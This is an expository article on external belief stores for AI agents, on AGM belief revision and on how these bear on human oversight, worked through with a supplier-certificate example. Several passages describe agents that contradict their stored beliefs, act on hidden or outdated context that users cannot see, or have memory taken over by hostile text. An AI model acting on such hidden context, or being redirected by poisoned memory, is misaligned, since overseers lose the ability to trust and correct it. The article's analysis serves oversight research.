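# External belief stores and principled belief revision for AI oversight

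## What an external belief store is

An external belief store is an explicit record, outside the weights of a neural network, of the factual statements an AI system is committed to. Most AI systems of the 2020s are built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, store the facts it learned, but nobody can read them to find out what the system takes to be true about a given company or drug. A belief store puts such statements where people can read them, correct them and trace them to a source. The main argument for building one is that this should make the system easier to oversee.

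Each entry in the store consists of a statement and information about it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep information between sessions, describes a stored item as a record with eight fields. These are its content, what permits it to influence action, who may use it and for what, whether it may change, where it came from, which decisions it has affected, what kind of item it is, and its date. According to the survey, most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. For factual statements, the most important additions are the provenance (the record of where the entry came from and how the system derived it) and the status (whether the system accepts, doubts or has withdrawn the statement).

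### The loop

A system with a belief store works as a loop. First, the writer, usually a language model, reads a document or receives an observation and proposes an entry. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) calls this proposal a candidate memory write and distinguishes it from admission, the decision whether to commit it to memory.

An admission check makes that decision. It may test whether the operator trusts the source, whether a signature is genuine, or whether the proposed sentence follows from the passage that the writer cites. An input that passes is called a validated input, but it can still be wrong, because a trusted registry can be out of date and a genuine notice can contain a mistake. Few published systems have a separate admission check. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 87 with validating it. Most of those 87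 validate information only implicitly, by filtering it when it is retrieved.

A revision procedure then reconciles the new entry with the old ones by looking for contradictions, choosing what to give up, and finding conclusions that have lost their support. The design in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) includes a simple rule of this sort, which marks topics for revision when a field they depend on changes. Each change to the memory either succeeds completely or fails completely, so a half-finished correction never becomes the current state.

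The reader is the component that answers questions or takes actions from the entries. It too is usually a language model, sometimes the same one that does the writing. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses its dependence on the store as a formula, which in simplified form is:

output = f(θ, what the agent observes now, what it retrieves from M)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and M for the store. A correction changes only M, so it requires no retraining. But the output still depends on θ, so it isn't guaranteed to follow the store when the weights and the store disagree.

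The last element is the overseer, the person or body that inspects and corrects the system. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a present-day tool that helps programmers do this with coding agents. After each run, the tool lists the stored items that went into the agent's prompt and gives each a verdict of violated, influential, not called for by the task, or without visible effect. It also shows whether each verdict rests on the agent's own citations or on a separate check of the whole exchange. A programmer who finds a violation can make that item compulsory in the next run.

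Researchers have paid much less attention to this end of the loop than to the beginning. Ding and colleagues found 88 works that touch on auditing how a system used its stored state, and 27 that offer any way to undo what a bad record caused. They present their collection as an overview of the field, not a complete count, so the proportions deserve more weight than the exact figures.

### Other places where a system can hold a fact

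Facts in a network's weights are called parametric knowledge. The network can use them without a lookup and can combine what it has learned across very different tasks, but they are hard to change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) gives the example of a country's head of state. To update that one fact, developers must retrain the model, edit its weights or patch it with further training, and each of these can disturb other abilities. Parametric knowledge is also hard to audit because it is spread over billions of parameters. A belief store does not replace it entirely, since the store's writer and reader both still depend on parametric knowledge to understand language.

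The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the surrounding software has added. People can read it, and most systems deliver store entries to the model by placing them there. But the window is temporary, and Zhou and colleagues note that every new session begins with partial amnesia unless something outside the window keeps the information. Even within a session, models use material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. A sentence in the window also has no source or date unless someone writes one in.

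Document retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, is closer to a belief store and easy to confuse with it. The software searches documents for passages similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. Other people wrote those passages, and retrieving them does not commit the system to their claims. If two passages conflict on whether a certificate is valid, a similarity search may well return both, and it cannot determine which is right or which is out of date. Ding and colleagues cite a measurement in which standard retrieval returned stale facts 15 to 40 percent of the time when the underlying knowledge was changing. A belief store may well draw on the same documents, but it has to arrive at a position on their claims.

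A written chain of reasoning is the intermediate text that many models produce before answering. Zhou and colleagues class it with the techniques that work through the context window. It can be informative, but it belongs to one episode and may contain guesses that the model tries and drops. If a person corrects a line in it, the correction affects at most the current answer. A correction to a store entry should hold for every later question that depends on that entry.

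### The supplier example

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI purchasing agent with a belief store about its suppliers. A certificate registry lists one supplier's certificate as valid, and an auditor reports that the supplier passed its last audit. Under the company's rules, either fact is enough for the company to use the supplier, but a tariff exemption depends on the certificate. A regulator later sends notice that the certificate was revoked.

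| Symbol | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a | The supplier's certificate is valid | The registry |
| b | The supplier passed its last audit | An auditor's report |
| q | The supplier may be used | Follows from a and, separately, from b |
| d | The tariff exemption applies | Follows from a only |
| ¬a | The supplier's certificate is not valid | The regulator's notice, which arrives later |

The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". The company's rules are written a → q, b → q and a → d, and the store holds them as entries alongside a and b. The rule a → d gives the exemption to a supplier with a valid certificate but does not cover a supplier without one. So if the system gives up a, it loses its reason to assert d but gains no reason to assert ¬d. A purchasing agent in that position should stop claiming the exemption, but it should not report that the exemption has been refused.

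A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it cannot be false while all of them are true. Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of a set A. Before the notice arrives, the store holds A = {a, b, a → q, b → q, a → d}, and Cn(A) contains these five sentences, q, d and infinitely many trivial consequences such as "a or b". No computer can list all of Cn(A), so a working store holds a belief base, which is a finite set of explicit sentences from which others follow. A belief set contains all its own consequences, and much of the theory deals with belief sets because they are simpler to reason about.

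The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions that Cn must meet. Every sentence in A is also in Cn(A), taking the consequences of Cn(A) yields nothing new, and adding sentences to A never removes any of its consequences. Because of the last condition, monotony, ordinary logic can't withdraw a conclusion when new information comes in, so a store needs a revision procedure. If ¬a is added to A, for example, d still follows because A still contains a and a → d.

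If a belief store holds both a sentence a and its negation ¬a, the result is worse than an outdated conclusion. A set of sentences is inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it, and every sentence in the language follows from an inconsistent set. Take any sentence x, such as "every supplier is exempt from every tariff". From a it follows that a or x is true, and ¬a rules out a, which leaves x. Since x could be any sentence, the set is useless as a guide to anything. A language model that finds both entries in its prompt will not go through this derivation, but it may answer from one entry today and from the other tomorrow, which an overseer would find almost as unhelpful.

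Something has to give way. If the system drops a, then q survives, because b still supports it, and d loses its only support. If the system rejects the notice instead, everything stays as it was. Logic does not choose between the two, and both the registry's listing and the regulator's notice passed the admission check. (The example takes both as statements about the present. If the registry's listing meant only that the certificate was valid last March, the two could both be true.)

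### From rule-based systems to agent memory

The idea of instructing a machine by telling it facts is almost as old as AI. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed an "advice taker" whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it", with little knowledge of how the program worked. The expert systems of the 1970s put a version of this into practice. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotic treatment, kept its medical knowledge as if-then rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine that chained the rules together. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of a 1984 book on the project, the physicians on the team found rules easier to understand than a network of linked facts, because they could follow and criticise the resulting lines of reasoning. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*,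 a later chapter, describes separate programs for consulting the system, explaining its conclusions and letting experts update its knowledge. Researchers then studied how such a body of statements should change. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 recorded the reasons for each conclusion, and the AGM model of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, set out conditions that a rational change of belief should meet. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, argue that the two traditions have still not been properly combined. They say the early programs ran but lacked a general theory, while the later theory offers little guidance on data structures or algorithms.

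*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added a belief store to a question-answering language model without changing the model's weights. Without the store, the model labelled nearly all true statements about common animals and plants as true, but it also labelled many false ones as true, including "a poodle is a bathroom". The store recorded each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a strength between 0 and 1. A constraint solver compared the answers with 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and changed labels to minimise the total weight of broken rules and overruled answers. A second mechanism gave the model relevant earlier answers along with new questions. The tests drew on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. With both mechanisms, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 69.3 to 86.6.

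The solver alone raised consistency to about 95 percent, but a consistent store can still contain errors. For example, the solver reversed the model's correct belief that a rat is not a cat, because weak evidence, such as rats having tails and catching mice, together outweighed the rule against it. Kassner and colleagues also briefly tested human correction. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected every wrong belief in the store, six on average, and final accuracy and consistency each rose two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections. They call this result preliminary. It also depended on a person who could recognise every error, which is easy for facts about poodles but much harder for supplier certificates.

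From 2023 onwards, similar stores spread into software for AI agents. MemGPT (2023) moved information between a small working memory and larger storage outside it. *MemDerive* (2026) notes that, among MemGPT's successors, Mem0 extracts and updates important facts, while Zep links stored information in a graph. Some 2026 designs draw directly on the older theory. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that Kumiho, a system by Park, implements revision that complies with the AGM conditions. *Belief Memory* (2026) instead stores several possible conclusions with probabilities, so that an early mistake does not erase the alternatives. A panel at the 2026 Olympia AI Data Infrastructure Summit argued that symbolic memory is explainable and memory in a model's parameters is not, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026).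 The panel's opinion concerns what people can read, and leaves open whether the system behaves as the readable part would suggest.

The regulator's notice raises three questions that have to be settled before anyone can rely on such a store for oversight. The first is which statement in the store should give way, and what should happen to the conclusions that rested on it. The second is whether the network follows the store. The agent may go on claiming the exemption because of its weights, or because of a summary it made last week. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the question of how an agent can revise beliefs at all when they are scattered across explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and parameters. The third is whether overseers catch more of the system's errors, and catch them sooner, than they would without the store. They may not, even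 if the store changes correctly and the network follows it.

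## When a stored entry counts as the system's belief

After the regulator's notice, the purchasing agent's store may contain the entry "the supplier's certificate is not valid". Whether this entry counts as the agent's belief depends on what kind of record the store is, and there are at least three possibilities.

The store could be a log of what the system has said. An entry is correct if the system said it, even if the statement was false. When the notice arrives, the earlier line "the certificate is valid" stays in the log because the agent did say it. A log helps an investigator reconstruct events, but it does not show what the agent accepts now.

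The store could be a list of public commitments, which are statements the system has accepted and must defend or withdraw when someone challenges them. Or its entries could be beliefs, in that they guide what the system does. A system can be committed to a statement without believing it. A company spokesman is committed to his employer's statements while he is on duty, but he may believe none of them. Likewise, a purchasing agent could report the revocation to everyone who asks and still claim the tariff exemption on its customs forms.

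### Commitments

The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced commitment stores in 1970, in his work on fallacies. *A dialogue model of belief*, a paper on inferring people's beliefs from their commitments, quotes his reasoning that a speaker who must stay consistent needs a store of his earlier statements to check each new one against. Hamblin called the store "a kind of persona of beliefs", which need not match what the speaker really thinks. He preferred the word "acceptance" because "belief" suggested hidden mental states, whereas anyone can establish what a person has said in public. For example, if a suspect confesses on videotape, the tape is evidence that he is committed to the confession, whatever he privately believes.

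The same paper sets out a simple dialogue system modelled on Hamblin's. Making a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and saying "no commitment" removes it. A participant asked "Why S?" must either withdraw S or give a statement from which S follows. If the other side shows that a statement follows directly from his commitments, he becomes committed to it as well and can't withdraw it on its own.

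Suppose an overseer asks the purchasing agent "Why d?", where d is the claim that the tariff exemption applies. The agent can answer with a, the claim that the certificate is valid, and the rule a → d. If it withdraws a, it has no answer left and must withdraw d. It also cannot disown d while keeping a and the rule.

These rules don't require a participant to act on his commitments. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, gives the example of Smith, who has often told his wife that family comes before work. When the day care centre calls about his sick daughter, he wants to stay in a business meeting, and his wife can fairly take this to reveal a different commitment. Walton divides a commitment store into a light side of explicit statements and a dark side of commitments that others may have to infer. In one of his formal games, if a player denies a dark-side commitment,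 the rules move it to the light side, where his opponent can use it. An overseer could similarly enter d in the store, as a commitment implied by the agent's conduct, if the agent's customs forms keep claiming the exemption. The agent would then have to defend d or stop claiming the exemption.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), traditional dispositional accounts hold that to believe something is to have certain tendencies to behave. Someone who believes a statement would agree with it if asked, show surprise if it turned out false, accept what follows from it, and rely on it when carrying out plans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also includes inner reactions. In his example from *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when he wants one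 and to feel surprised if he finds none.

What a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they think umbrellas work and would rather stay dry. Most recent philosophers in this tradition have therefore given up trying to define each belief by outward behaviour alone. For the same reason, a single action by the purchasing agent seldom shows what it believes. If it claims the exemption, it may have ignored the revocation, or it may have applied a rule about grace periods.

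The main rival view, representationalism, holds that believing a statement involves having a stored representation of it, and that this representation must play the right role. An entry in a belief store seems to meet the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula for water. The robot can act like a person with that belief because it tends to retrieve the sentence when it is relevant. So on either view, storing a sentence is not enough for belief.

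Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, apply this idea to AI agents that keep files of sentences about their observations and goals. They argue that these sentences function as beliefs and desires because the agent's program specifies how the language model uses them to decide what to do. Their argument does not require the agents to have genuine mental states, and the word "belief" does not imply them here either. (Whether the network has beliefs of its own that developers could edit is a separate matter.) However, the argument seems to rely too heavily on the program, which can deliver a sentence to the language model but can't make the model act on it.

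An agent that reports the revocation but keeps claiming the exemption seems to be what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between case, in which it is not quite right to say either that the agent believes the exemption was revoked or that it doesn't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he applies the term to people who sincerely endorse a statement whenever they think about it but mostly act as if it were false.

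### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a written note can be one of a person's beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the information in it plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her. A twin who was identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but had written "51st Street", would walk to 51st Street.

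"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make the word "belief" fit the entries in Otto's notebook. The notebook is always available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He endorses that information automatically. He also consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there. A language model that reads from a store meets some of these conditions better than others.

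The availability of stored entries depends on the surrounding software. Some agents receive them with every request, while in others the model has to call a search function. Clark and Chalmers say that if someone sometimes answered "I don't know" without checking his Filofax, its contents would count less clearly as his beliefs. A language model can also fail in a way that Otto can't. He has no memory of the address to use instead of his notebook, but the model has extensive parametric knowledge, which may be out of date, and can answer fluently from it without looking anything up.

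Access to stored entries is often unreliable. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a weak link to the rest of her mind. They still credit her with beliefs, but would hesitate if she struggled to retrieve them and only sometimes succeeded. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) cites a test in which the top five search results from the memory system Mem0 included roughly 50 to 60 percent of the relevant items. Otto would soon stop relying on a notebook in which he could find only that share of what he needed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent has no indication that its archive contains a critical fact.

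Automatic endorsement means that Otto does not stop to ask whether the notebook is right. *Nautilus Compass* notes that memory systems are built on the assumption that the model will treat retrieved entries in the same way, and argues that this fails over long sessions. But it isn't obvious that an overseer should want fully automatic endorsement. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after the agent first encountered it. Kim Sterelny raised a similar worry about Otto, which Clark discusses in *Memento's Revenge*. Other people can tamper with a notebook because it exists in a shared space, so its owner has reason to check what it says. Clark grants the danger but denies that people check everything they perceive. A belief store can ease the problem by checking entries mainly when they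 are admitted, so that the model reading them can more safely trust those that pass. The model would also have to take account of each entry's status and treat a doubtful statement as doubtful.

The past-endorsement condition fits worst. An admission check is at most a substitute for conscious endorsement, and some entries were never anybody's view. *ConMem* (2026) describes stored inferences that a system attributed wrongly or carried too far. If an overseer replaces a with ¬a by hand, the network never endorsed the new entry either. Clark and Chalmers leave open a similar case, in which someone has tampered with Otto's notebook. They doubted that belief requires past endorsement, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or interference with their memory. A store meant for oversight has to drop the condition, because other people's corrections must take effect.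 It needs to record provenance instead, so that people can tell a correction from sabotage.

Most critics attack the comparison with Inga. According to Clark, the most common response is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and acquires the belief about the street when he looks. Clark answers that Inga could equally be said to believe only that her memory holds the address, and that the extra step explains nothing in either case. His answer is plausible for Otto, who uses the notebook without thinking about it, but less so for an agent that has to decide whether to search its store, because that decision is a real step that the agent can get wrong.

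Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that the notebook affects Otto's actions only by giving him an occurrent belief, one active in his mind at the time. If Otto's twin misread "51st" in his own notebook as "53rd", he would walk to the same street as Otto. Gertler thinks the same holds for Inga's memory, and concludes that stored beliefs of either kind are not strictly part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers had called that position extreme, since it rules out many beliefs that people attribute to each other every day. Gertler's causal point seems correct, since an entry in a belief store has no effect unless something reads it, and for such a store this point matters more than where the mind ends.

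Gertler also describes Elsa, whose thoughts a demon controls. The demon is always there, his messages take no effort to access, Elsa can't help accepting them, and she once willingly gave him control. The case meets all four conditions, yet Elsa would surely regard the demon as outside her own mind. This should worry anyone who wants to use Otto's conditions as a safety standard. The conditions test whether entries govern behaviour but not whether they should, so a store that an attacker had taken over could meet them too.

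Another objection is that a text is too inert to be knowledge. Terry Dartnall argued that having a chip in his head containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not mean he knew any nuclear physics. Clark replies that whether information counts as knowledge depends on how it guides reasoning and behaviour once someone retrieves it. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes a point similar to Dartnall's about AI agents. If an agent's only lasting changes are to its notes, each session begins from the same frozen weights, and the agent can accumulate facts without becoming more competent when it works without its notes. This is a serious limit for an agent that should learn to judge certificates, but it matters much less for recording that one certificate was revoked.

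### Three conditions for a belief store

An overseer can leave the nature of belief unsettled. What she needs to know is whether the store shows which facts the system will act on. For that, three conditions have to hold:

1. What matters gets written. If the system relies on a factual claim in a decision that matters, the claim has an entry.
2. What is written gets used. When an entry bears on a decision, the reader receives it and takes it into account.
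3. Nothing else overrides it. If an entry conflicts with the weights, an old summary or an instruction file, the system follows the entry. New evidence can overturn an entry, but only by changing the store.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold. For the first, suppose the notice never came and the store correctly records a valid certificate. The supplier then starts shipping from a new factory. The agent assumes, from what it learned in training, that a certificate covers all of a company's sites, and claims the exemption. It has used every relevant entry and contradicted none of them. But the claim depended on an assumption that has no entry, so an overseer who checked every entry in the store would find nothing to correct. No system can record everything it assumes, so someone has to decide which kinds of fact matter enough to record.

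For the second, suppose the store records the revocation and a buyer asks which supplier can deliver 500 brackets most cheaply by May. The question mentions neither certificates nor tariffs, so a similarity search does not return the entry. The agent ranks the suppliers by list price without mentioning that the exemption is now in doubt. *Keep It InMind*, a benchmark for agent memory, concerns cases like this, where a stored fact is relevant but nothing in the current question indicates it.

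In a failure of the third condition, the agent retrieves the revocation and mentions it in its working notes. But it also has an instruction file for customs forms that lists the supplier as exempt, and it follows the file. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark for conflicts between an agent's memory and its files of procedures, and traces these conflicts to the lack of a principled ordering between equally warranted sources. An engineer could supply an ordering here by ranking the store above the instruction files on questions of fact, but ranking the store above the network's weights is much harder.

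### Stored memory and operative context

*Operative Contexts*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes stored memory from the operative context, which is the information that actually guides an agent's behaviour. The overseer would need to see this context. In the bracket example, the revocation is in stored memory but never enters the operative context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes people's standing beliefs, whose content is stored, from their occurrent beliefs, whose content is active, for instance in working memory.

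The workshop paper defines silent contextual misalignment as a failure in which outdated, uncertain, wrongly scoped or otherwise unsuitable information guides an action while remaining hidden from the user. Much of the harm comes from the information being hidden, since the buyer could have objected if the agent had written "exemption claimed under the customs instructions". *MemoSync* describes a related problem, a gap between what a developer expects an agent to remember and what its memory contains. A developer can find that gap by reading the store, but this will not reveal silent misalignment, because every entry may be correct.

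*Operative Contexts* proposes stress tests for four abilities. For the purchasing agent, conflict revision might mean dealing with the clash between the registry and the regulator before placing an order, and scope control might mean keeping one supplier's revocation from affecting its view of others. Task-demand selection might mean raising the certificate when asked about tariffs but not when asked about delivery dates. Uncertainty preservation might mean that an entry marked as doubtful is still treated as doubtful when the agent fills in a form.

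The paper also argues for contextual inspectability, so that users can see the context behind an action and help to repair it. Saving the agent's prompts would give users part of that context. A prompt shows which entries the model received but not which of them it relied on, and it may omit an assumption that came from the weights, like the one about the new factory.

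## The AGM postulates for rational belief change

Once the regulator's notice has passed the admission check, the purchasing agent's store could lose only the registry's listing, or the listing and the tariff exemption, or everything it held about the supplier. The AGM model offers postulates for judging such changes. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave the model its standard form, and *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still describes it as the field's "gold standard". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. A legislature that repeals a provision faces a similar problem, because other provisions may still imply the one it repealed.

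The model represents what a system believes by a belief set K, so K = Cn(K). It has three operations, in which φ stands for any sentence:

- Expansion, K + φ, adds φ and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ φ, gives up φ without asserting ¬φ.
- Revision, K * φ, adds φ and gives up enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Expansion is defined simply as K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}), or K and φ together with everything that follows from them. Contraction and revision have no such definition. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) imagines a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one entry must be removed, but logic alone does not determine which. If the owner gives up the claim about swans, she must also decide whether to keep weaker versions of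 it, such as "all European swans except this one are white".

*Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) explains that AGM also makes two assumptions about the input. The first is that the world has not changed between the old beliefs and the input. A store can handle a changing world by attaching a time to each sentence. The second is that the input is more reliable than the old beliefs, which is doubtful when both passed the same admission check.

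### The eight revision postulates

In the table, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in", ∧ means "and", and ψ is a second sentence.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | For someone correcting the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*φ = Cn(K\*φ) | The result contains all its own consequences | A correction brings its consequences with it |
| Success | φ ∈ K\*φ | The result contains the input | A correction always takes effect |
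| Inclusion | K\*φ ⊆ K+φ | The result contains nothing beyond what K and φ jointly imply | A correction does not bring in unrelated claims |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K\*φ = K+φ | If φ is compatible with K, nothing goes | Adding a compatible fact deletes nothing |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K\*φ | Only an impossible input produces a contradiction | A sensible correction leaves no contradiction behind |
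| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K\*φ = K\*ψ | Wording makes no difference | Two overseers who phrase the same correction differently get the same result |
| Superexpansion | K\*(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K\*φ)+ψ | Revising by both sentences yields no more than revising by φ and adding ψ | A combined correction adds nothing that the separate steps would not |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K\*φ, then (K\*φ)+ψ ⊆ K\*(φ∧ψ) | If ψ is compatible with K\*φ, it yields no less either | A combined correction loses nothing that the separate steps would keep |

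The first six postulates are the basic ones. The other two, superexpansion and subexpansion, are easier to understand together. If an overseer enters that the certificate is invalid, and then enters a compatible fact about the supplier's new address, she should end up with the same beliefs as if she had entered both at once.

People often violate the AGM postulates, but Camargo (2026) argues in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that this does not refute them, because they describe rational revision, not actual behaviour. Camargo also notes that after revision by ¬a, the belief set contains ¬a and its consequences but not the fact that somebody reported ¬a. This limit matters more for oversight, because a store that satisfies every postulate still needs a separate record of provenance.

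### Contraction, and how it relates to revision

An overseer who stops trusting the registry but has no evidence that the certificate is invalid needs contraction. She wants the system to stop asserting a without starting to assert ¬a. Contraction has eight postulates of its own. In the table, ∩ stands for the sentences two sets share.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | For someone correcting the system |
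|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷φ = Cn(K÷φ) | The result contains all its own consequences | What remains still has its consequences |
| Success | If φ is not a logical truth, φ ∉ K÷φ | The sentence really goes | Deleting a claim also removes every way of deriving it |
| Inclusion | K÷φ ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in | A deletion never adds a claim |
| Vacuity | If φ ∉ K, then K÷φ = K | Giving up what K lacks changes nothing | A mistaken request to delete does no harm |
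| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K÷φ = K÷ψ | Wording makes no difference | The phrasing of the request does not affect the result |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷φ)+φ | Adding φ back restores everything | A deletion is easy to undo |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K÷φ) ∩ (K÷ψ) ⊆ K÷(φ∧ψ) | What survives giving up φ, and also survives giving up ψ, survives giving up "φ and ψ" | If one of two entries is wrong, claims that could do without either are safe |
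| Conjunctive inclusion | If φ ∉ K÷(φ∧ψ), then K÷(φ∧ψ) ⊆ K÷φ | If giving up "φ and ψ" costs φ, it costs everything that giving up φ costs | If φ turns out to be the entry that goes, the claims that depend on it go too |

Recovery is the most disputed of these, and it fails for many finite stores.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of contraction and expansion:

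K\*φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

To revise by ¬a, the system must first give up a and then add ¬a. If it added ¬a while K still contained a, every sentence would follow, and the result would not show what the system had believed before.

The Harper identity, after William Harper, defines contraction in terms of revision:

K ÷ φ = K ∩ K\*¬φ

The system keeps the beliefs it holds now and would still hold if it learned that φ was false. To find out what the system would lose by deleting a, an overseer can therefore ask which of its current beliefs would survive the regulator's notice. Gärdenfors gives theorems showing that the identities turn a contraction that satisfies the contraction postulates into a revision that satisfies the revision postulates, and vice versa. The step from contraction to revision does not need the recovery postulate, so a critic of recovery can still accept the whole theory of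 revision.

### Partial meet contraction

Postulates describe what a good contraction looks like but not how to compute one. Alchourrón and colleagues' construction, partial meet contraction, has three steps:

1. Find the remainders. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply φ and is as large as possible, so that adding back any other sentence from K would make it imply φ. K⊥φ is the set of all remainders.
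2. Apply a selection function, γ, which picks one or more of the remainders as the best.
3. Keep only the sentences that all the selected remainders share. In symbols, K ÷ φ = ∩γ(K⊥φ).

Suppose a small store contains only the registry's listing and one company rule, so that K = Cn({a, a → q}), and the only simple sentences in its language are a and q. Counting logically equivalent sentences as one, K contains eight sentences: a ∧ q, a, q, a ↔ q, a ∨ q, a → q, q → a and a trivial truth. (The sign ∨ means "or", and ↔ means "if and only if".) By the Levi identity, revising by ¬a begins with giving up a. There are two remainders, Cn({q}) and Cn({a ↔ q}). No remainder can contain both q and a ↔ q, because together they imply a.

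Suppose γ picks only Cn({q}). After adding ¬a, the agent believes that the certificate is invalid and the supplier may still be used. If γ picks only Cn({a ↔ q}), adding ¬a yields ¬q, and the agent believes that the supplier may not be used, although nobody told it this and the company's rules do not imply it. Picking exactly one remainder is called maxichoice contraction. Gärdenfors reports that when the input contradicts K, revision by this method always produces a belief set that contains, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. It would be absurd for a system to have an answer to every question after learning that one certificate was invalid.

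Full meet contraction, which picks both remainders, looks more cautious. Apart from the trivial truth, the remainders share only a → q. Adding ¬a then gives Cn({a → q, ¬a}), which equals Cn({¬a}) because ¬a already implies a → q. The agent no longer has a view on q. That seems right in this tiny store, where q had no support apart from a.

In a larger store, the same method removes far too much. Take the full supplier store, which also contains the audit result b. Since K contains a, it also contains b → a. Together b and b → a imply a, so no remainder contains both, and at least one remainder contains b → a but not b. The intersection of all the remainders therefore lacks b. The same argument applies to every sentence in K that does not follow from ¬a, including entries about other suppliers and the price of steel. After the system adds ¬a, its store contains only ¬a and its consequences.

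Yet full meet revision satisfies all eight postulates. Jin and Thielscher note that Hans Rott calls the common description of AGM as a theory of minimal change "a pure myth", and full meet revision is his main evidence. Vacuity protects old beliefs when the input is compatible with them, but when the input contradicts them, the postulates do not require the system to keep any belief that the input does not imply.

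AGM allows many results between these extremes. If the language has just the four simple sentences a, b, q and d, the supplier store has eight remainders, one for each combination of truth values that b, q and d could have if a were false. A selection function can pick any non-empty group of them, so revising by ¬a has 255 possible results, each compatible with all eight postulates. If the company does not allow its rules to be revised, 63 remain. One of these is the sensible result, in which the supplier passed its audit, the company may use it, and the agent has no view on the exemption. In another, the agent still believes d after losing the only support for it. AGM permits this because a belief set does not record which sentences the system derived from which. Finite belief bases are meant to supply this information.

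Alchourrón and colleagues also proved a representation theorem, which shows that a set of postulates and a method of construction define the same operations. An operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic contraction postulates (all but the two about conjunctions) if and only if it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. So anyone whose contractions satisfy these six postulates is using a selection function, even if they haven't written one down.

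### Where the preferences come from

The two postulates about conjunctions prevent a selection function from picking remainders on a different principle each time. A contraction satisfies all eight postulates if and only if its selection function always picks the best remainders according to a single transitive ranking.

Ranking remainders is hardly practical, since each is an infinite set of sentences. Epistemic entrenchment ranks individual sentences instead. A sentence is more entrenched if it is more useful for inquiry or planning, and the system should give up the least entrenched sentences first. The expression φ ≤ ψ means that ψ is at least as entrenched as φ. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

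- Transitivity: if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
- Dominance: if φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. Giving up ψ means giving up φ too, so it cannot be the smaller loss.
- Conjunctiveness: φ ≤ φ∧ψ or ψ ≤ φ∧ψ. To give up "φ and ψ", the system has to give up at least one of them.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside it are exactly those that rank lowest.
- Maximality: only logical truths can rank highest.

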